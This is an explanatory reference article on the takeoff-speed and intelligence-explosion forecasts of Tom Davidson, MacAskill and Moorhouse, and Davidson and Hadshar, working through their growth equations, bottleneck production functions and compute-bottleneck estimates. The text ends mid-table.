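# Tom Davidson, Open Philanthropy and Forethought on takeoff speed and the industrial explosion

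## The three studies and the ideas they rely on

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern when machines will match people at intellectual work. In three linked studies between 2023 and 2025, Tom Davidson and colleagues examined how fast events would move around and after that date. The studies cover the passage from AI that could do a modest share of the world's intellectual work to AI that could do all of it, the pace of science and engineering afterwards, and the growth of robots and factories. In each, the researchers had to decide how to treat things that thinking cannot supply by itself, such as laboratories, experiments and computer chips.

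### Who wrote what

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the number of years between two milestones: AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, published the report on 27 June 2023. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so even plumbing includes some. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing hardware to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task. AI can reach both milestones before anyone has made the switch, so the effect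 on the economy may come later.

Davidson uses "takeoff speed" to mean the time between the milestones, so a smaller number means a faster takeoff. The median in the simulations is about three years. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the phrase instead refers to the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

The other two studies come from Forethought, a small research nonprofit. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025. The paper draws on Davidson's work on feedback loops in AI research, though Davidson is not an author. Most of it concerns the political and moral problems that very fast change would bring. MacAskill and Moorhouse first estimate how many years of technological progress, at the average pace of roughly the past century, might fit into one decade. They think a hundred years' worth is more likely than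 not. The decade starts soon after AI matches the combined research effort of humans, whenever that happens.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (May 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar turned to physical production. They estimated how long the world's stock of robots and other machines that do physical work would take to double once such machines can make more of themselves without human labour. They guess that this doubling time would initially be a year or a few years. They call the piece a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

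These numbers don't form a single forecast, because they use different units and start from different events. We can't infer from a three-year takeoff how long a factory takes to build, and a robot population could double every year whether progress in medicine, for example, is fast or slow.

### From AI research to factories

The studies share a mechanism. Research depends on cognitive labour, the thinking part of the work, and for most of history people have supplied all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's effective supply of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. AI that can do research adds to the supply of researchers, and some of these AI researchers can work on improving AI. Better AI then provides more researchers, or abler ones, who improve AI again. The improvement need not involve new hardware. Davidson measures progress by effective compute, the amount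 of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling that efficiency counts as much as doubling the computation.

A feedback loop of this kind does not have to explode. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox working on the next photocopier, so it slightly sped up the development of its own successors. The effect died out almost at once. AI progress could also speed up briefly and then fade if, for example, the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation managed only a factor of 1.5. For rapid and sustained progress, each doubling of inputs has to at least double the output, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the odds that AI software meets this condition are roughly even.

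An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress caused by AI doing the AI research. It would happen inside data centres and produce better AI. A technology explosion is a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across many fields. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in the output of robots, power stations and goods, as machines build more machines without human labour. One can happen without the others, at least for a while. For example, AI could improve every month for a year while drug trials ran on their usual schedule and steel mills produced no more than before.

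Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. Physical tasks are harder to automate, partly because office work leaves plenty of documents to learn from, whereas data about handling objects are expensive to gather. Robot technology also improves more slowly. They estimate that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, while that of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. Finally, a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies immediately, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot design would still need years to build millions of robots.

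The order is not strict, because the explosions reinforce one another. More factories mean more chips and more electricity for AI. Some technologies may also have to wait for the industrial explosion, because the necessary experiments require large new facilities.

### Diminishing returns to research

Economists distinguish two reasons why adding researchers speeds up progress by less than one might hope. The "fishing out" effect is that ideas get harder to find as humanity discovers more, because people make the easy discoveries first. The "stepping on toes" effect is that researchers waste more effort when more of them are searching at the same time, chiefly by duplicating one another's results.

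MacAskill and Moorhouse put both into one equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. $S$ is research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse count in equivalents of human researchers, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ represents stepping on toes. If it were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of research. They use 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers work only about 30 times as fast ($100^{0.75} \approx 32$). The exponent $\beta$ represents fishing out. They use 2.4, so doubling the level of technology cuts the growth rate from a given research effort to about a fifth of what it was. Research effort has to rise about ninefold to restore the old rate.

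That sounds harsh, but the historical record is harsh too. The values come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the world's effective number of researchers rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed about the same. (MacAskill and Moorhouse also quote a growth rate of 4.3% a year for 1930 to 2015. That compounds to about 36-fold, so the 20 is a loose figure.)

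$\lambda$ is the less certain of the two exponents, because historical data do not cleanly separate it from $\beta$. If there is no duplication, the same data give a $\beta$ of 3.1. A $\lambda$ of 0.75 may also be too pessimistic for AI. A 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, attributes about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew, because the most able people had entered first. Copies of an AI system would not become less able as their number rose. Davidson's 2023 model also includes both effects, and he ranks the penalty for working in parallel third among the assumptions that matter most for takeoff speed.

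### Equipment as a drag or a ceiling

Even if researchers never duplicated work or ran short of easy ideas, they would still need instruments, materials and computing hardware. To estimate how much faster research would go if thinking became abundant while these physical inputs stayed the same, economists use a production function, a formula that calculates the quantity of output from the quantities of inputs. The answer depends heavily on which formula they choose.

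Take thinking $T$ and equipment $E$, and weight them equally. The Cobb-Douglas function multiplies them:

$$Y = T^{0.5} E^{0.5}$$

The constant-elasticity function (CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution") adds them up in a particular way:

$$Y = \left[0.5\,T^{\rho} + 0.5\,E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ determines how easily one input can replace the other. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When $\rho$ is negative, the inputs are complements, like lorries and drivers. Past some point, more of one is of little use without more of the other.

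If both inputs are 1, output is 1. If thinking then rises to 100 while equipment stays at 1, Cobb-Douglas gives an output of $\sqrt{100}$, which is 10. For CES with $\rho = -0.5$, the thinking term $100^{-0.5}$ is 0.1, so the bracket is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The outer exponent is −2, so output is $0.55^{-2}$, or about 3.3. As thinking rises further, its term shrinks towards zero, but the equipment term keeps the bracket above 0.5, so output stays below $0.5^{-2}$, which is 4.

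| Thinking multiplied by | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.2 | CES, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 3.9 |
| no limit | no limit | 32 | 4 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, fixed equipment slows the growth of output but doesn't cap it, and every further hundredfold increase in thinking still raises output tenfold. Under CES with a negative $\rho$, equipment is a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits output however plentiful the others are. With $\rho = -0.5$, the gains also come early, since a sixfold increase in thinking is enough to double output, which is half of the maximum. Only more equipment can raise that maximum, and doubling equipment raises it from 4 to 8. In a world like that, a technology explosion could not go far unless physical production also grew.

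The top row of the table shows that the formulas differ by only about 3% when thinking doubles, and a doubling is roughly what economists get to observe. Davidson points out in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), another rough note, that the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in many of the studies that estimate $\rho$, while an intelligence explosion would raise cognitive labour by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Because both formulas fit the data almost equally well, we can't use the data to determine which one holds for a 10,000-fold increase.

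People disagree about $\rho$. Davidson reports economic estimates from −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100. The research group Epoch AI has pointed to a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson thinks $\rho$ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that, given time, people reorganise production around whatever input is abundant, and estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. Another, specific to AI, is that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, so the scarce input is not really fixed.

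Whitfill and Wu estimated $\rho$ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but their answer depends heavily on how compute is defined. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, $\rho$ is positive if compute means all the computation that goes into research, which would make chips and thinking substitutes, and very different if it means the scale of the largest experiments. That post also questions whether CES suits the problem, because the formula is static and a feedback loop unfolds over time. Even so, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) combines research tasks through a CES function in which they are complements.

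The three studies do not agree on a formula. Davidson and Hadshar use neither Cobb-Douglas nor CES, and work from production times and cost trends. MacAskill and Moorhouse use Cobb-Douglas when they allow for physical inputs, with a weight of 0.7 on thinking and 0.3 on the physical side. They base these weights on the share of research spending that goes to labour. With these weights, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises research effort about 25-fold, and more thinking can keep raising it without limit. Davidson's 2023 report uses CES, with −0.5 as the best guess for how strongly the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest.

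## Davidson's 2023 model of the path to full automation of cognitive work

Davidson estimates takeoff speed by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need to train AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can readily do essentially all cognitive tasks) than to train AI that can do only 20% of such tasks. The speed is how fast the effective compute in the largest training run grows.

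Davidson's model extends Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with living things to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson's median estimate is $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations, while the largest public training run in mid-2022 used about $3 \times 10^{24}$. He assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough in 2020, and that better algorithms reduce that amount. On these assumptions, AGI comes from improving and enlarging existing kinds of AI, without a wholly new approach.

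### The distance

Davidson's best guess is that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

Subtraction gives an upper bound. If AGI needs $10^{36}$ operations, and a system trained with $10^{27}$ could not yet do 20% of tasks, the distance is below nine orders of magnitude. (Davidson's summary also derives a bound of 7.5 from the largest training run at the time. The inputs he gives there actually yield 11.5, but the slip does not carry into the final estimate.)

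GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much training computation as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, would take AI from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. In the full version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, he also extrapolates language-model test scores, which suggest that AI would master the easiest test with four or five orders of magnitude less computation than the hardest. Real jobs vary more than tests do, which would widen the gap.

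Extrapolating from human brain sizes gives a much shorter distance. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points. Twenty-four such increases make a brain ten times as large and add about 110 points, which seems enough to get from one milestone to the other. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training computation, the distance is two orders of magnitude. Davidson admits that this extrapolation is heroic. It also puts intelligence on a single scale, whereas AI can be superb at one task and useless at another. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. Because AI's abilities are uneven in this way, quite limited AI can take over 20% of tasks early.

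The distance would exceed five orders of magnitude if the first 20% of tasks needed training only on problems that last seconds, while the rest needed training on problems that last months. But it could be shorter because fitting AI into half of a job is awkward, so organisations might automate little until AI can do nearly everything. The final figure of four orders of magnitude is mostly a judgement about how much weight to give these considerations.

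### From eight years to three

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities, so their growth rates add up:

$$g(\text{effective compute}) = g(\text{software}) + g(\text{operations per dollar}) + g(\text{dollars spent})$$

Davidson expects investment to rise sharply once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. In his simulations this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Software efficiency then doubles about every 2.2 years. Operations per dollar double about every three years at first, and faster later, as research spending accumulates. The money spent on the largest run grows for two reasons. The world makes more chips, doubling output about every three years, and one developer uses a larger share of them. The share can rise quickly, but only until it reaches a cap of around 10% of the world's computing power. (Davidson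 gives its growth both as threefold a year and as 72%. At the continuous rates he uses, 72% is only about a doubling, and that slower figure fits his totals better.)

Altogether, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, slowing to 0.4 once the share stops rising. In a simple calculation, the rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three, at 0.4 a year, take about eight years, which is how long takeoff would last if developers kept building better AI but never used it.

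The Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson designed and the research group Epoch AI programmed, replaces that calculation with a simulated economy. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and the results determine how much capital and compute are available at the next step. The simulation includes delays that the simple calculation omits, such as the wait between designing a better chip and manufacturing it. These delays lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. When Davidson then lets AI contribute to research and production, takeoff shortens to about five years.

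Finally, Davidson and Epoch ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from between a conservative and an aggressive value. They redrew any set that implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This excluded many large distances, because a large distance combined with an easily trained AGI would put the 20% system in the past. The median distance fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work brought it down to 2.9. (The online description of the model gives 3.6, apparently from another version.)

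| Percentile | Simulations (years) | Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The simulated figures exclude runs that don't reach full automation before 2100, which are at least a tenth of the total. Davidson's own median is almost the same as the simulated one, but he adjusted the results in both directions. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% in general, to allow for the ordinary friction of developing and deploying AI.

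Takeoff could take less than a year without a jump. If the distance is only two orders of magnitude, one company could cover it by buying most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and making its training run 100 times as large.

### How partial automation speeds up research

If AI takes over half of all tasks, the people who did them move to the other half, which then has twice as many workers per task. If AI then matches human output per task, total output doubles. AI can soon do far more than that, because there can be many more AI systems than there were workers. How much this helps depends on how much the human tasks limit total output. With Davidson's best guess for the CES parameter, −0.5, even unlimited AI on its half adds only a further factor of four, so automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight.

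If AI does a fraction $x$ of tasks, output rises by a factor of between $1/(1-x)$ and $1/(1-x)^3$. This factor is between 1.25 and about 2 when AI does 20% of tasks, and between 4 and 64 when it does 75%, so most of the acceleration comes late in the process of automation.

Davidson applies the same logic to research, with research done per year in place of economic output. The gain from AI multiplies the gain from human investment, so if spending doubles the inputs to chip research and AI doubles them again, the inputs quadruple. The faster pace doesn't last by itself, because researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner. In the simulations, automation still cuts the time between the milestones by a factor of about 2.5.

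### Capital, chips and manual work

Davidson's model assigns some tasks to capital, meaning machines and equipment, and assumes that neither people nor AI can do them. Building a house, for example, takes physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace. Without this assumption, output would become proportional to the number of AI systems once they could do every cognitive task. Davidson estimates that with unlimited AGI but no additional capital, world output would rise about sixfold and hardware research would go about 100 times as fast, though he calls these numbers a "wild guess". In a footnote to the full report, he instead puts the maximum increase in output at about fourfold.

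The limits are temporary because the simulated economy invests part of its output in new capital. They also constrain the economy more directly than they constrain takeoff, which ends when AI *could* replace all human cognitive labour. A shortage of machines delays that point only by slowing research or reducing what the world can spend on chips.

In software research, computing hardware for experiments takes the place of capital. Developers need chips to test new algorithms and to train and run the resulting systems, and the supply of chips depends on factories. Davidson based his growth rate of 22% a year on several loose comparisons. Revenue at TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, had grown by 14 to 29% a year. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew by 20 to 45%, but governments achieved that partly by refitting existing factories, which won't work for advanced chips. A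 new chip factory takes two to five years to build. Davidson would be surprised by growth below 10% or above 40%.

Davidson treats manual work much more briefly than cognitive work. In the full report he says that AI without a body will not automate physical labour unless robotics makes it possible. A plumber's cognitive tasks include interpreting what they see and hear, choosing a plan and deciding each movement, but the movements themselves are physical. The three-year figure therefore does not show when machines could do a plumber's whole job. The model's production functions have no separate term for robots. Davidson's estimate of the economic gain from automating 20% of tasks initially ignores the manual part of jobs, but he notes that including it could halve the gain, while more plentiful output from AI could double it.

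The model also omits the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, the time it takes people to change jobs, and the supply of training data. Davidson expects deployment lags to be short in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and have no wary customers. Data could make takeoff faster or slower, depending on how quickly developers can produce more of it. He assumes how fast investment grows and doesn't model why companies would choose that rate.

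### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson expects less than a year to pass between AGI and superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at essentially every cognitive task. His main reason is the quantity of AI labour. By the time developers can train AGI, he argues, they will have enough hardware to multiply the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold, with AI researchers that never sleep and may think faster than people. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, so the next doubling might take a month or less. Earlier AI systems would also have sped up the design and production of chips.

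The one-month estimate is optimistic, partly because it starts from a doubling time of one year. Davidson chose a more cautious 2.5 years for the simulations, which a tenfold speed-up would cut to three months. The one-month estimate also assumes that research speeds up as much as thinking does. If the number of chips stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight, ten times as much thinking makes research only 3.2 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas, and 2.3 times as fast under CES with a parameter of −0.5. A doubling that used to take a year would then take about four or five months. That might still produce superintelligence within a year, but only if a few doublings are enough.

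Davidson acknowledges that costly experiments, or training runs that last months, could hold progress back. He expects less than a year even so.

### Whether software progress needs more chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by using far more computing per employee, thinking and computing can probably replace each other easily. The paper expresses this as an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the two are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements.

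Whitfill and Wu first counted all research computing as one input and estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments. An explosion driven by software alone would then require discoveries to get easier as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

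The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments, the key input to the second version, is therefore an assumption, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also insecure, since it fell to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, with a different calculation of computing prices.

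In his Forethought note four months earlier, Davidson had already addressed the idea that large experiments are the scarce input. He argues that researchers might be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, but a weaker one against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and may have made up for the drop in experiments.

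He adds that economic estimates of bottlenecks reflect the effect of more workers, but not of cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. Davidson concludes that chips would probably not limit progress much early in an explosion, while cognitive labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. That is slightly optimistic given his preferred range for the CES parameter, −0.2 to 0. With 1,000 times the cognitive labour, research goes about 32 times as fast if the parameter is 0, but only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2. Overall, he gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

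In September 2026 Davidson co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). They report estimates by Ho and Whitfill of the returns to research effort in three areas of AI. If the returns exceed 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, though two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Davidson's 2023 figure for software, based on spending, was 1.25. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stay at those levels and nothing else slows progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

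That calculation leaves out limits on computing power. It also uses an average exponent of 1.4 on research labour, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually find that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of their work is duplicated. The exponent may be higher here because computing power grew alongside the workforce and some of its effect was attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that such confounding would bias the estimated returns upwards. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counting computing power as an input cuts the estimated returns about threefold, to below 1.

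Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that an explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they do not know whether experiments must. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, while other results may only appear at full scale. Davidson's view that chips need not stop software progress is therefore still tenable, but it depends on how large experiments need to be, which nobody has established.

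### Events since 2023

In Davidson's main simulations, the median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, and a tenth of the runs reached that point before 2030. These dates depend heavily on how much computation AGI needs. When he lowered the median requirement from about $10^{36}$ operations to $10^{31}$, the median year became 2033 and the median takeoff lasted 1.7 years.

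Progress since then looks more like the second set of results. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI did by itself, with people giving only broad oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Extrapolating recent trends, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

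AI has also improved quickly at work outside AI companies. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

We can't conclude from any of these numbers that AI has passed the 20% milestone and that the three-year period has begun. Davidson's percentage covers cognitive tasks across the whole economy. Code is one product of one kind of work, and people may still decide what to build and check the result. The 26% is closer to a share of tasks, but it comes from a single company and from the sort of work that Davidson expected AI to automate first. In one of his examples, AI has already automated 40% of research tasks when it reaches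 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy.

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, but it leaves out the cognitive part of in-person jobs, such as the plumber's diagnosis. It also counts whole projects, and an agent that fails a project may still have done most of its tasks. The 41.3% figure could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to the milestone. The index also does not measure hardware supply. Even an agent that completed every project would not meet Davidson's definition until there were enough chips to run it in place of everyone who does such work.

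## Whether experiments would hold back a century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in a decade across science and engineering as a whole, not only in AI research. To convey the scale, they replay the past century at ten times the speed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. At that speed, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929.

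### How much thinking a century needs

MacAskill and Moorhouse count the decade from when AI reaches parity with human researchers, meaning that AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. In 2025, they thought this was likely within two decades. They estimate how fast AI's research effort would grow after that, and compare it with the growth needed for a century of progress in a decade.

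In early 2025, by their estimate, the number of AI researchers the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability became ten times cheaper each year and the computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold. In their conservative scenario for the decade after parity, the number grows fivefold a year, or ten million-fold ($10^7$) in total. In that scenario, a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from getting larger, and AI does not set off a feedback loop in software. Algorithms still become 10,000 times as efficient over the decade, and computing power for running AI rises 1,000-fold. In the aggressive scenario, which includes a feedback loop, total growth reaches $10^{14}$-fold.

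Later in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the conservative rise as "ten billion-fold", which is 1,000 times the figure in their table. The table is right, since 10,000 times 1,000 is $10^7$. The scenario is also less conservative than its name suggests. It assumes more progress in algorithms than their "moderate" forecast for the coming decade, in which algorithms improve only 1,000-fold even though training runs keep growing. This is odd because training runs have stopped growing in the conservative scenario, and they derive the 1,000-fold figure from a historical link between larger training runs and better algorithms. The version on Forethought's website adds the caveat that making models larger may bring smaller and smaller gains.

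How much growth is enough depends on the equation for technological progress introduced earlier:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{0.75} A^{-2.4}$$

If research effort $S$ grows by 4% a year, the level of technology $A$ eventually grows by $0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4$, or 1.25% a year, which multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century. To fit that progress into a decade, technology must grow ten times as fast. Research effort must therefore first jump about 21.5-fold, because $21.5^{0.75}$ is 10. It must then keep growing ten times as fast as usual, to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this to be 40% a year, which compounds to about 29-fold over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly 620, which is why they say research effort must rise by a factor of 600 or more.

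That threshold is a little low, because ten years of 4% growth compound to 48%, not 40%. With this correction, the same method gives almost 1,100. If effort climbs steadily instead of jumping at the start, solving the equation gives about 2,600. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 1,000 later in the paper.

All these thresholds are far below $10^7$. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this much effort would improve technology about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the equation directly gives about 33-fold, or 280 years, which still supports their conclusion. The improvement is much smaller than the increase in effort because of diminishing returns. Even without better algorithms, the extra computing power would increase effort 1,000-fold, which is close to the threshold.

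### Adding equipment and waiting

The argument so far counts only thinking as an input to research. Research also needs people or robots to do physical work, equipment such as pilot plants, and experiments that nobody can speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that all of these would slow progress, and they give their estimates of the slowdown in footnotes.

One footnote adds physical inputs using the Cobb-Douglas formula, giving thinking a weight of 0.7 based on labour's share of research spending. If physical inputs don't grow at all, ten million times as much thinking is equivalent to $10^{7 \times 0.7}$, or about 80,000, times as much research effort. That is still far above 600, and under the progress equation it produces about 170 years of progress.

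The case holds even if the weight on thinking is fairly far off. It fails only if the weight is below about 0.4, or about 0.5 with the stricter threshold of 2,600. The weight of 0.7 may be too high, because researchers' pay also covers physical work. But physical work would have to account for between 30% and 43% of that pay to lower the weight that far. The choice of formula matters much more than the weight.

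Another footnote deals with experiments that researchers must run one after another. AI researchers would do the tasks that can run in parallel first. Eventually extra researchers would have almost nothing useful to do except wait for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse, crediting the economist Phil Trammell with the idea, represent this with a logarithm:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k \ln S$$

Here each tenfold increase in research effort adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress, instead of multiplying it. The equation also leaves out the fishing-out effect, so ideas never get harder to find. When effort rises $10^7$-fold, annual growth in technology goes from 1.5% to 19.6%, about 13 times the normal pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this is so close to the tenfold pace needed for a century of progress in a decade that the case "no longer seems clear", especially after accounting for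 ideas getting harder to find.

The concession should go further, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario falls short of a century if the logarithm is roughly right. In that scenario, technology reaches 13 times its normal pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows at a steady rate, the pace rises in a straight line from 1 to 13 and averages about 7, so the decade contains roughly 70 years of progress. The aggressive scenario reaches about 130 years, but again only because ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the logarithm as an illustration and do not fit it to data.

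### Why they expect a century anyway

In the main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that physical constraints would probably not prevent a century of progress in a decade. They point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so it is not limited to the rate of the slowest ones. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology might advance enough to compensate.

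This works if progress means a count of discoveries, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do count scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances in their prose. But their equation measures total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. This is an average across the economy, and fields that advance quickly tend to lose weight in it. Farming became so productive that it now makes up less than 1% of American GDP, and further gains there barely affect the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive. If fields that need only thinking made up a tenth of the average and everything else kept its normal pace, those fields would have to move 91 times as fast as normal to bring the average up to ten times the normal pace.

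In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy. He gives the example of health, where someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so greatly extending life requires progress against many diseases at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect abundant thinking to make experiments far more productive. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing and analysing them. It could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, while people who used to do the thinking moved into laboratories. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what it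 produced in one.

This is a better argument, because an experiment that teaches researchers twice as much is worth two experiments. But the gain may not carry over to the larger task. Jones also observes that AlphaFold radically improved one step of drug design but has not by itself sped up the whole process very much. And while better planning can reduce the number of drug trials that fail, it can't shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

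Finally, AI researchers would have abilities that people lack. They could be experts in many fields at once, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention general relativity, which Einstein reached as much through mathematics and thought experiments as through data. Speed would also help, since one fast researcher doesn't duplicate work as a crowd does. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that making researchers 1,000 times as fast is worth about ten times as much as having 1,000 times as many of them. These advantages are good reasons to expect more or better thinking, but weak reasons to expect more progress where equipment is the constraint, because the conservative scenario already has ten million times as much thinking.

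### If equipment sets a ceiling

With the CES formula from Davidson's 2023 report, and his best guess of −0.5 for $\rho$, equipment sets a ceiling on research effort. The calculation below is this reference's own, and none of the three studies makes it. It keeps MacAskill and Moorhouse's weights but replaces their formula with Davidson's. $C$ is thinking and $P$ is physical inputs, and both start at 1:

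$$S = \left[0.7\,C^{-0.5} + 0.3\,P^{-0.5}\right]^{-2}$$

As thinking grows without limit, its term approaches zero and research effort approaches $P / 0.3^2$, or about 11 times $P$. More thinking can therefore raise research effort at most about 11-fold if physical inputs stay fixed. Even if AI supplied unlimited thinking from the first day, the progress equation gives only about 35 years of progress in the decade.

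Reaching 600-fold would require physical inputs to grow at least 54-fold in ten years, doubling about every 21 months. The true requirement is higher, because 600 is a low threshold. Assuming unlimited thinking, the progress equation gives about 130-fold growth, a doubling every 17 months. More informative experiments could meet part of this requirement. If researchers learned five times as much from each experiment, a 54-fold requirement would fall to about 11-fold.

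The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. The table uses the 600-fold threshold and unlimited thinking throughout.

| ρ | Weight on physical inputs | Most that research effort can rise if physical inputs are fixed | Growth in physical inputs needed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
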